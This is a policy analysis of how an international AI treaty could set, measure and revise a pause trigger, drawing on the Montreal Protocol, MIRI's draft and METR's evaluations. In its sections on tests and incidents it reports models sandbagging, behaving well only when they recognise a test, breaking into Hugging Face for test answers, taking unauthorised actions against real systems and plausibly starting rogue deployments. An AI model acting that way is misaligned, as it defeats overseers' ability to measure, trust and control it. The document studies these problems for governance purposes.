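The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* contains something closer to a trigger. A developing country could delay the main cuts by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per head of CFCs and halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, when the treaty took effect for it or at any time after that until 1999. For a country of 50 million people, the limit was 15,000 weighted tonnes. A country's population and reported consumption determined whether it qualified, without a vote.

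This threshold postpones duties for countries below it, which gave them a reason to stay there. A capability threshold that starts a pause would give companies a similar reason to keep their test scores down, either by limiting their systems' capabilities or by manipulating the tests. Because the Protocol's threshold is set per person, China, which had about 1.15 billion people when it joined in 1991, could have used some 345,000 weighted tonnes a year and still qualified. A per-person limit on AI computing would likewise favour China over the United States because China has more people.

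### The CFC-11 that nobody had reported

Every party was supposed to stop producing CFCs by 2010, except for small exempted uses. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

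That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. A year after the first paper, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace the source of the gas. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The stations were not sensitive enough to emissions from most of the rest of the world to account for the remainder.

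Chinese officials inspected factories and closed illegal plants. By 2019, global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes in a single year and were roughly back to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China had fallen back too.

This was a success, as supporters of the Protocol often say, but a slow one. Emissions had been rising for about five years before anyone published the fact, and finding the main source took another year. The delay did limited harm because the ozone layer recovers over decades. The treaty's own reporting system had missed the cheating, and scientists caught it because CFC-11 drifts across borders and stays in the air for decades. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace. The adjustment procedure could not help either, since the limit was already zero and voting to change countries' obligations cannot make them comply.

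### What an AI version would adjust

An AI agreement could copy the division between weights and schedules. Suppose it limits training to 10²⁷ FLOP, as in the invented treaty, and a developer plans a run with 6 × 10²⁶ operations of initial training and 2 × 10²⁶ of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. If every operation counts equally, the run totals 8 × 10²⁶ and is legal. If experts found that a reinforcement learning operation added three times as much ability as one of initial training, the parties could give it a weight of 3. The run would then count as 1.2 × 10²⁷ and exceed the limit.

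The schedule would include the training limit, the size at which a data centre must be declared, and how often testers examine models. A panel from national AI institutes could recommend changes to any of these. New kinds of duty, such as a ban on publishing certain research, would need an amendment that each government ratified.

The ozone timetable would be far too slow for AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of its previous level every year. If so, a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much after one year as a run three times as large would have at the start. After a four-year review cycle, it would achieve as much as a run 81 times as large. Even if the parties proposed an adjustment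 immediately, it would take effect a year later, when the limit would already be three times too loose. The estimate is based on historical trends, and progress has since sped up.

Reviewing an AI agreement's numbers every few months would help, but it may be better to also copy a clause from the original 1987 Montreal Protocol. The clause required countries to cut CFCs to half their 1986 level from July 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Countries that wanted to avoid the cut therefore had to win the vote. The clause was never tested because, before that date, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

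An AI compute limit could fall in the same way, from 10²⁷ FLOP to 3.3 × 10²⁶ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁶ after two, unless the parties voted to keep it higher. If the estimate of yearly progress was right, the limit would hold AI ability roughly constant without anyone having to act. The panel could recommend a different rate if the estimate was wrong.

### How MIRI's draft would revise its thresholds

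The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and make a Coalition Technical Body responsible for keeping that limit current. The body could test models trained with compute between the monitoring threshold and the ban to find out how capable a model can now be for a given amount of training compute. Its director-general would then propose changes to the thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research.

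The director-general could make such a change immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but it would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

This is much faster than the ozone procedure and gives experts more power, since the ozone panels can only advise. Other countries would have much less power than under the ozone procedure, because they could recommend amendments but only the council could adopt them. MIRI's *Summary* says the council's membership is "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two powers.

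Scher and colleagues think the vetoes would protect the agreement from pressure to relax its limits. The vetoes would block a formal relaxation, but they would also block tightening, and a fixed limit becomes looser in effect as methods improve. MIRI's ban on research into better algorithms is meant to slow this down, but its drafters still expect some progress, so the technical body would also test models. If a new method cut the compute needed for a dangerous model sevenfold, the director-general could lower the limit the same day, but either government could let it go back up a month later. A sevenfold cut is about the gain that came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by one estimate.

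MIRI's researchers have also published a version with no vetoes. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council has fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. If members could not agree on a new threshold within 24 hours, a majority of those voting would decide. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could lower the limit even if the United States and China both objected. Scher and colleagues say geopolitical realities justify the two-member council, and they are probably right.

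### Would either government accept being outvoted?

The United States ratified the Protocol in 1988 and China joined in 1991, and both thereby agreed that other countries could tighten their limits without their consent. In 1990 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American schedule whenever the parties sped up the Protocol's. In 2006, however, a federal appeals court refused to treat a decision of the parties about methyl bromide exemptions as enforceable domestic law, partly because it doubted that Congress could hand such power to an international body. The parties' decision was not an adjustment, but if a vote under an AI agreement stopped an American company's training run, a legal challenge would raise the same doubt.

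Countries also had much less to lose from being outvoted on ozone than they would on AI. Chemical companies had or could develop substitutes, and the same companies often sold them. The Fund helped developing countries pay for the change. Countries that stayed out lost access to trade in the chemicals, and from 1993 any party had to count its exports to them as its own consumption. An AI agreement could imitate the trade penalties by supplying advanced chips only to members, though China already faces American limits on chip exports. It could not easily offer a substitute for the most capable AI, or compensate a government that believed it had lost a military advantage.

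The comparison partly holds. A few companies design and make nearly all advanced AI chips, much as a few chemical companies made most CFCs, and inspectors can count computing power in roughly the way they count tonnes. But they cannot count capability this way. The ozone parties knew what a tonne of CFC-11 was and argued about how fast to phase it out, while AI negotiators would also have to argue about what a test score means.

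The difference matters most for the trigger. Ozone adjustments tighten duties that countries already have, so a country that loses a vote has to do faster what it had already agreed to do. Suppose the best model scores 150 on the invented treaty's test and the parties vote to lower the trigger from 160 to 140. That vote would start a pause, because the best model already scores above the new trigger. No ozone vote did anything as abrupt, and a government that would accept a tighter version of an existing duty might well leave the agreement over a sudden pause.

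The Montreal Protocol offers one partial precedent for bringing a duty into effect by vote. When the parties added HCFCs and methyl bromide to the treaty in 1992, they left the dates for developing countries open and gave themselves until 1 January 1996 to set them by the adjustment procedure, which they did in December 1995. Countries that ratified the 1992 amendment had agreed to be bound by dates they had not seen, but they knew that dates would be set and roughly what kind of cut to expect. To use this method, an AI agreement would have to describe the pause in full and leave only its starting point to a vote.

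If an AI agreement had only two parties, one in each voting group, requiring a majority of each group would let either government veto a change. Adding more countries would make it possible for a party to be outvoted, which would make the two most important countries less willing to sign. If votes depended on computing power, as they once depended on CFC consumption, the United States could probably block any change alone.

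The vote is the part of the procedure least likely to carry over to AI. The United States and China might accept being outvoted on how to count operations or which tests to run, where a wrong decision would do them little harm. They would almost certainly insist on a veto over the training limit and the trigger, so the drafters would do better to work on what happens when there is no agreement. MIRI's thirty-day rule could be reversed, so that an emergency cut stayed in force until both governments voted to lift it. Neither government could then let a dangerous limit return by doing nothing. But this would also give great power to a director-general whom neither government could dismiss alone, so both would have to trust that person more than they now trust each other.

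## What could serve as the trigger, and how far below the danger should it sit?

Two governments have to agree on what a trigger measures before they can argue about revising it. The main candidates are training compute, general capability scores, tests for specific dangers, the speed-up of AI research, and serious incidents. All five measure danger only indirectly, so the drafters must also decide how far below the danger to set the trigger.

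AI companies' own thresholds are of little help in choosing a trigger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of an expert workshop, describes them as largely qualitative. A company can work with a phrase like "significant help to a novice" because it interprets the phrase itself, but rival governments need a trigger they can both interpret the same way.

### Training compute

Training compute has the great advantage that officials can know it before the model exists, because the developer has to plan the run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favors compute as the trigger partly for this reason, and partly because tests for dangerous abilities can find only the dangers that somebody has thought to look for.

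The number is harder to agree on. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Only four of them set a compute limit above which training would be forbidden, and those limits range a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. They differ because the drafters are guessing how much compute a dangerous model needs, not because they disagree about how to count operations. The amount needed falls as methods improve.

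A developer can also stay under a compute limit without lying, for example by training a small model on the answers of a larger one. To stop developers from moving work to the later steps of training, MIRI's draft gives those steps a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on MIRI's draft, also proposes monitoring even small clusters if they could run a catastrophically dangerous model. These additions make sense, but they make the rule more complicated and intrusive.

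Al Ramiah and colleagues, like MIRI's drafters, would use tests to decide when to lower the limit, but they want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

### General capability scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place models on a single scale. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, estimates each benchmark's difficulty by comparing models tested on several of them. The index can therefore remain usable after any one benchmark stops being useful. A treaty could use an ECI score as its trigger, so negotiators wouldn't have to design a new test.

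The best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A further acceleration is less certain. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's figures showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

The tests that feed such an index contain mistakes. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, and models' scores rose, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. If a treaty had required a pause once a model reached a certain score on that test, the corrections alone could have triggered it.

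METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, the time a human expert takes to complete a task. A model's horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The evaluators run the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fit a curve relating its success rate to task length. The horizon used to double about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's early 2026 revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months.

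By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, a notice added when METR included an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Shorter horizons are uncertain too. In a note on its methods, METR (2026) reported that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, although most models' results barely changed. It also estimated that errors in the human completion times might justify cutting the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. A 60% cut would mean that the published figures are two and a half times the correct ones.

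The drafters would also have to choose a level of reliability. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about one hour at 80%. "Can do a day's work" could describe either standard, so a treaty that didn't specify the success rate would make disputes likely.

### Tests for specific dangers

Testers can instead check whether a model could help with a particular kind of harm, such as making a virus or breaking into a network. In research cited by IFP, models have designed working viral genomes and outperformed human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. Outperforming virologists on these questions does not show that an untrained person with such a model could make a weapon, though "better than expert virologists" would have sounded like a sensible trigger a few years ago.

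Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggests starting with an experiment that would clearly persuade policymakers to stop development, such as the bioweapon trial Karnofsky described, and then finding the closest version that testers could run. If the two governments agreed on that version in advance, a positive result would be harder to dismiss.

Cyber tests can be more realistic, since testers can let a model attack a copy of a real network, but they can still go wrong. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to one test, so any score they earned that way did not show how well they could do the test's tasks. The break-in itself was much stronger evidence of danger than a high score would have been.

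Narrow tests are probably the easiest for a company to game, because it could train a model to do badly at virology without making it less useful to most customers. This makes the model safer if the training removes the ability, but if the ability is only suppressed, a little further training may bring it back.

### The speed-up of AI research

Most proposals in 2026 focus on the danger of AI that builds better AI. The obvious indicator is how much AI already speeds up AI development, though this is one of the hardest to measure.

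The cheapest method is to ask people how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable at the median, and 3 times as fast. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew of METR's 2025 experiment, in which experienced software developers worked 19% more slowly with AI while believing that it had made them faster.

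For the same reason, METR (2026) thought a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

A controlled trial would be better, but METR could not complete its next one. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that developers had come to rely on AI so much that they would not work without it, even in a comparison group. This is awkward for a trigger, because it becomes harder to find out what research would look like without AI as AI comes to matter more to research.

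AI can also speed up researchers more than it speeds up research. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run on chips, and AI makes the other half three times faster, the project takes two-thirds as long, a speed-up of only 1.5 times. METR's November assessment of Anthropic avoided some of these problems by using internal data, but Anthropic controls that data and decides who may see it.

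### Serious incidents

Governments could also have the agreement take effect only after something goes wrong. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute reported 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people.

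A real break-in is hard to explain away, which matters a lot when the parties are rivals. But a rising number of reported incidents may only mean that more people use AI or that more of them report problems, and an incident severe enough to frighten two governments into stopping may also be too severe to recover from. Near misses would give earlier warning. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's SB 53 with the EU's AI Act that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that were each too small to count. Tying a pause to incident reports would make companies even less willing to file them.

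| Indicator | When officials can read it | Main source of error | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods need less compute | Move the work to later training |
| General capability scores | After training | Flawed questions, or tasks too easy for the best models | Train on the test, or train the model to underperform |
| Tests for specific dangers | After training | Dangers nobody thought to test for | Suppress one subject |
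| Research speed-up | After months of use | Nobody left to compare with | Choose which records to show |
| Serious incidents | After something goes wrong | Patchy reporting | Keep quiet |

Training compute is the hardest trigger to fake but the weakest indicator of danger. Governments could learn the most about danger from how much research has sped up, but the companies hold nearly all the evidence of that.

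### What a test result leaves out

Karnofsky's paper treated failure on an easy test as fairly good evidence that a model could not do something harder. This holds only if testers get the model's best performance, which they often don't. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, one model's results on a standard test varied from 74% to 80% depending on the settings. Whether that model crossed a trigger set at 77% could therefore have depended on which settings the testers chose. Results vary even more on tests in which the model acts on its own, because much depends on the tools and instructions it is given.

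Models also do better when they have more computing power to work on each problem. The commentary *AI #172* argues that safety testers should keep adding computing power until it stops helping, and calls their failure to do so a major weakness. Test results also go out of date, because a model that fails a test this month may pass it next month without further training if someone invents better tools.

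Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is harder to deal with. A company might train its model to do badly on the treaty's tests, or the model might do so of its own accord. The AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably catch a company doing this by training the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out a hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to fail.

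Evaluators had an AI system read the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this helped them conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many cases of cheating. The method depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing, which is one reason Wagman's list of warning signs includes development practices that make AI systems less transparent.

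A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Good tests are easier to recognise because their tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, unlike most real work. This is a bigger problem for tests of what a model is inclined to do than for tests of what it can do. A model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, even if it recognised the test, but a model that declines to steal a password may have done so only because it was being tested.

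Finally, the most capable model may not be among those tested. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and by August 2026 it had none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. For a separate risk report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which a treaty limited to released models would not have covered. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing.

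### How large the safety margin must be

Because measurements are uncertain and governments are slow, the trigger has to sit well below the danger. How far below depends on three quantities:

- *D*, the number of months in which the indicator doubles;
- *L*, the total delay in months for measuring, deciding and acting;
- *e*, the factor by which the measurement may be wrong.

Call the dangerous level *X* and the trigger *T*. When testers report a value of *T*, the true value could already be as high as *e* × *T*. It then keeps growing for *L* months until the restrictions take hold, which multiplies it by 2^(*L*/*D*). To stay below the danger,

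*T* ≤ *X* / (*e* × 2^(*L*/*D*)).

In the invented treaty, testers visit every three months, so a new model could wait that long for a test. The test itself might take two weeks, as METR says testing takes at least one to two. The council would then have thirty days to rule, and stopping the training runs would take another six weeks. That makes *L* about 6 months. If *D* is 4 months and *e* is 2, the trigger must sit below the danger by a factor of 2 × 2^1.5, or about 5.7. If *D* falls to 2 months, the factor is 16.

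Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. The table shows where the trigger would have to be, and how much monthly testing would help by cutting *L* to 4. The error factor is 2 throughout.

| Doubling time | Margin if *L* is 6 | Trigger | Margin if *L* is 4 | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.6 | 46 hours | 3.0 | 56 hours |
| 4 months | 5.7 | 30 hours | 4.0 | 42 hours |
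| 2 months | 16 | 10 hours | 8.0 | 21 hours |

Every trigger in the table except one is above the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. The exception is 10 hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed in February 2026. On these assumptions, a treaty based on the time horizon would either need longer test tasks than METR had in 2026 or take effect as soon as the parties signed it.

The formula assumes steady growth, the assumption most likely to fail if AI is speeding up its own development. If *D* is 4 months when the trigger is met but falls to 2 months halfway through the delay, the required factor is about 9.5. Drafters who had allowed for a factor of only 5.7 would overshoot the danger by about 70%. They could guard against this by using the shortest doubling time they think plausible, though this would make the pause start earlier.

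The formula also works only for quantities that grow by multiplying, such as compute and the time horizon. For a test with a maximum score, the drafters have to subtract the points that models could gain during the delay. The best score in the invented treaty rose from 70 to 163 in nine months, or about 31 points a quarter. If the danger begins at 160 and the delay is six months, the drafters should subtract 62 points and set the trigger no higher than 98, even if the measurements are perfect. The model that scored 104 in June would then have set off the pause. With the trigger at 160, the best model might be able to do all 200 jobs before anyone had to stop.

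None of this corrects for a wrong guess about *X*. If AI becomes dangerous at a horizon of one week rather than one month, every trigger in the table is about four times too high. Wide disagreement about *X* is a good reason to keep *L* short, because frequent tests and a quick ruling help whatever *X* turns out to be.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

A proposal published online in September 2026, in time for the Trump–Xi summit, instead starts from breakout time, an idea taken from the Iran deal. The permitted level of AI would be low enough that a capable, well-funded team that broke the rules would need two to three years to reach a dangerous level. The proposal counts AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons.

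The author would be satisfied with one year between the trigger and the danger, which should give slow institutions time to react, but does not trust anyone's estimates of that gap. Because AI helps to build the next AI, the last fifth of the way to danger should take less time than the fifth before it. If an estimate turned out to be three times too long, a three-year target would still leave a year, which would be enough, while a one-year target would leave four months, which might not be.

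This target may require states to withdraw existing models. The author thinks that fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, and that the best models of September 2026 are therefore already too close to it. The author suggests destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, but calls this a gut instinct. The trigger for such a treaty would already have been met.

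With a doubling time of 4 months, the two-year target spans six doublings, so the permitted level would have to be 1/64 of the dangerous level. If the danger begins at a time horizon of 167 hours, the limit would be about 2.6 hours, slightly above the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

The effect of withdrawing models is also limited, because nobody can recall *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. The author estimates that these are only six to eight months behind the leading models. Even if every company destroyed its best models, a violator working at the current pace would start 18 to 32 months from the danger.

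Restricting chips is the other way to lengthen breakout time. A violator with few chips progresses more slowly. If its doubling time were 12 months instead of 4, two years would bring only a fourfold increase, and the limit could be about 42 hours. Capping a cluster's speed works the same way. One proposal led by Andrea Miotti, listed in *How to Catch a GPU*, would cap each cluster at 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would need more than three years to reach the proposal's training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

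The case for destroying models therefore depends on how many chips a cheat could hide. If Plan A is even roughly right about how slow a secret project would be, good control of chips would meet the target without withdrawing any models. A state that openly left the agreement with all its chips would move much faster than a secret project, though its rival would see it leave and could resume development too. Negotiators over Iran could calculate breakout time from the number of centrifuges and the stock of uranium, but for AI it depends on a forecast of how quickly research would go, and forecasters disagree about that by decades.

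### False alarms and missed alarms

A wide margin makes false alarms more likely. With *D* at 4, *L* at 6 and *e* at 2, an accurate measurement would start the pause four months earlier than necessary, and a measurement twice the true value would start it eight months early.

Suppose a one-year pause causes a loss of one unit, as in the earlier example, and reaching the danger unprepared causes a loss of 100. If a pause would prevent the larger loss, it is worth starting whenever the chance of danger is above 1%, so the rule would still be a good one even if most alarms were false.

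Now suppose that the danger is present at one test in fifty, and that the test catches it 90% of the time but also gives a false alarm 10% of the time. Only about 16% of alarms would then be real, but this is still far above 1%, so the parties should stop every time. With four tests a year, however, they would have a false alarm about every two and a half years, and it is hard to imagine a government stopping its leading companies for a third time after two unnecessary pauses. Besides losing a year, each false alarm makes the next real one easier to ignore.

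People who disagree about AI risk tend to disagree about whether missed alarms or false alarms matter more. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, which makes missed alarms more likely. Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that their models are safe, which makes false alarms more likely. IFP worries that a frightened public might demand badly designed measures, such as a ban on data centres, and notes that slowing AI could also delay new cures. A missed alarm is worse if it leads to permanent loss of control, but false alarms also do harm.

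### Combining indicators

Using several indicators lets the parties reduce one kind of error while accepting less of the other. Under an "any of" rule, the restrictions begin when any one condition is met. PauseAI's threshold, for example, covers any model that is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, has a very large number of parameters, or is expected by its developers to be more capable than GPT-4. Under an "all of" rule, every condition must be met. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, for example, pauses a model only if it is above the compute threshold and the institutes judge its risk unacceptable.

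The table assumes that each indicator catches 90% of real dangers, gives a false alarm 10% of the time, and errs independently of the others. As before, the danger is present in one test in fifty.

| Rule | Real dangers caught | False alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| Any of two | 99% | 19% | 10% |
| All of two | 81% | 1% | 62% |
| At least two of three | 97% | 3% | 41% |

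Requiring two of three indicators is better than relying on one in every respect, but the advantage shrinks if the indicators fail together. A model that underperforms on purpose would lower its general score, its time horizon and its virology test result at once, so three such tests are not much better than one. A better set would combine a test with training compute and evidence from inside the company, such as the measured speed-up of research.

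An "any of" rule is also harder to get around than an "all of" rule, because a developer must stay below every limit instead of only the one it finds easiest. Suppose a pause begins only if a model is trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP and scores above 160. A developer could avoid the pause by training at 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, however high the model scores.

The parties could make a mild response easier to trigger than a severe one. For example, a thirty-day freeze and a new round of tests might follow if a model's time horizon passed 16 hours, if outside evaluators found that a company's progress had doubled in speed, or if an AI system broke into outside computers that nobody had told it to attack. A year-long pause would require at least two of the three. A false alarm would be bearable because the first freeze is short, and the new tests would give a doubtful government better evidence before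 it had to accept the year-long pause.

The Hugging Face break-in and METR's November estimate of Anthropic's progress would already have triggered both stages in 2026. Governments that thought this too early would have to raise the thresholds, which would leave them less time to act once those thresholds were crossed.

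## Who would decide that the threshold has been reached, and when the restrictions end?

Whatever indicator the parties choose, someone has to decide whether AI has reached the threshold, and rival governments can interpret the same test differently.

Suppose the invented treaty's testers report the December score of 163 out of 200, against a threshold of 160. The leading state, whose company built the model, objects because someone had posted worked solutions to five of the jobs online, where the model could have learned them in training. The model completed all five, so the leading state wants to remove them from the test, which would reduce the score to 158. The other state agrees that the five jobs are spoiled but replies that a shorter test needs a lower threshold. The model completed 158 of the remaining 195 jobs, or 81%, and the original threshold of 160 out of 200 is 80%. Both calculations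 are correct, but the drafters never specified whether the threshold was 160 jobs or 80% of the jobs.

### Five ways to settle it

An automatic rule would start the pause as soon as the testers filed a score above 160. Here they filed 163, so the pause would start and no government could block it. But the rule cannot deal with spoiled jobs, or with anything else the drafters did not foresee. The two sides would also argue much harder at the start, when they chose the jobs and wrote the scoring rules.

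A technical panel, perhaps with two scientists from each state and a chair from a third country, could investigate the complaint. It could write five new jobs, rerun the test and have an answer within a few weeks. If the scientists split along national lines, the chair would decide alone, so both governments would care a great deal about who chaired the panel.

Scholefield and colleagues would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development. The institutes already employ people who test frontier models, but they are government bodies. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department and the British one is part of the science ministry. China was not a founding member when the institutes formed an international network in 2024. In the disputed case, the leading state's institute would probably report 158 and the other state's institute 81%, so the network would need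 a voting rule to choose between the two figures.

In the invented treaty, a political council with three members from each side decides whether the threshold has been reached. The council splits 3–3, so the pause does not start. Governments would probably accept a council more readily than any other arrangement because neither side could be outvoted, but this also makes it the least likely to lead to a pause.

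The parties could instead let a panel's finding take effect after thirty days unless the council votes to reject it, so a tied vote would start the pause. This resembles the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, except that any participant in the nuclear deal could start snapback with a complaint. Here, a state that is behind in AI would first have to convince the panel that the threshold had been reached.

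Since 1995, the World Trade Organization has used a reversed vote, in which a ruling in a trade dispute becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States found another way to block rulings. From 2017 it refused to approve new judges for the appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few to hear a case. A losing country can now prevent a ruling from becoming final by appealing it. For starting a pause, the reversed vote still looks like the best of the five, but panel members would have to stay in office until both governments agreed on their successors.

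| Who decides | Outcome of the disputed case | Who could block a pause | Easiest way to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Pause starts | Nobody, once testers file the score | Keep the model from the testers |
| Technical panel | New test, then a majority vote | Neither state alone | Hold up the choice of chair |
| Network of institutes | Institutes split | Depends on the voting rule | Ask for more tests |
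| Political council | No pause | Either state | Postpone the meeting |
| Finding that stands unless voted down | Pause after thirty days, if the panel finds for it | Both states together | Leave panel seats empty |

### A plan that leaves the procedure open

Plan A gives an example of such a dispute, set in 2031. A Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, because a model that gains new abilities after release would make earlier safety tests worthless. Chinese regulators see no problem. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. In the scenario, countries generally ban whatever a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, considers unsafe.

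In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project objects that this is hardly a procedure. Agreements are supposed to narrow what countries fight over, but under this one the stronger side wins much as it would have with no agreement. The lack of a procedure is more serious because Plan A deliberately leaves each country able to destroy much of the other's computing power. If the presidents cannot agree, they have no agreed step to take before resorting to that. The critic also doubts that anyone can devise a procedure both countries would accept, since one that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

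A co-author of the plan replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. Open research and a strong deterrent against cheating would, in the co-author's view, improve on the present even if governments then improvised case by case, and the group would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The critic answered that leaders would not sign on those terms. Nuclear deterrence, the critic argued, works partly because radar shows whether missiles are in the air, while the nearest equivalent for AI would be a panel of experts known for disagreeing with one another.

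The reply is fair as a comparison with having no deal, but it doesn't explain why either leader would accept so much exposure without knowing how disputes would end. Even a modest rule would help. Both governments could, for example, suspend a disputed technique for ninety days while a panel examined it. In the 2031 case, the Chinese company would lose three months, and the presidents would have the panel's report when they spoke.

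### Anthropic rules on its own threshold

No treaty body has had to make such a ruling about AI. The closest case is Anthropic's decision in November 2026 that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways for Anthropic to meet the threshold. The first is to build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. In the second case, Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling in speed, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

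Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

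On 2 November, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, it warned investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

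METR had published its own findings on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on them for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the ratio was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

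If a treaty had required a pause at a ratio of 2, a reading of 1.9 would not have triggered an automatic rule. If a council had decided instead, its members could have cited METR either for or against a pause. The rule's wording would matter as much as the number. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. That is enough for Anthropic's rule, which requires only that AI account for a substantial part of it, but would not be enough for a rule that required AI alone to double the pace.

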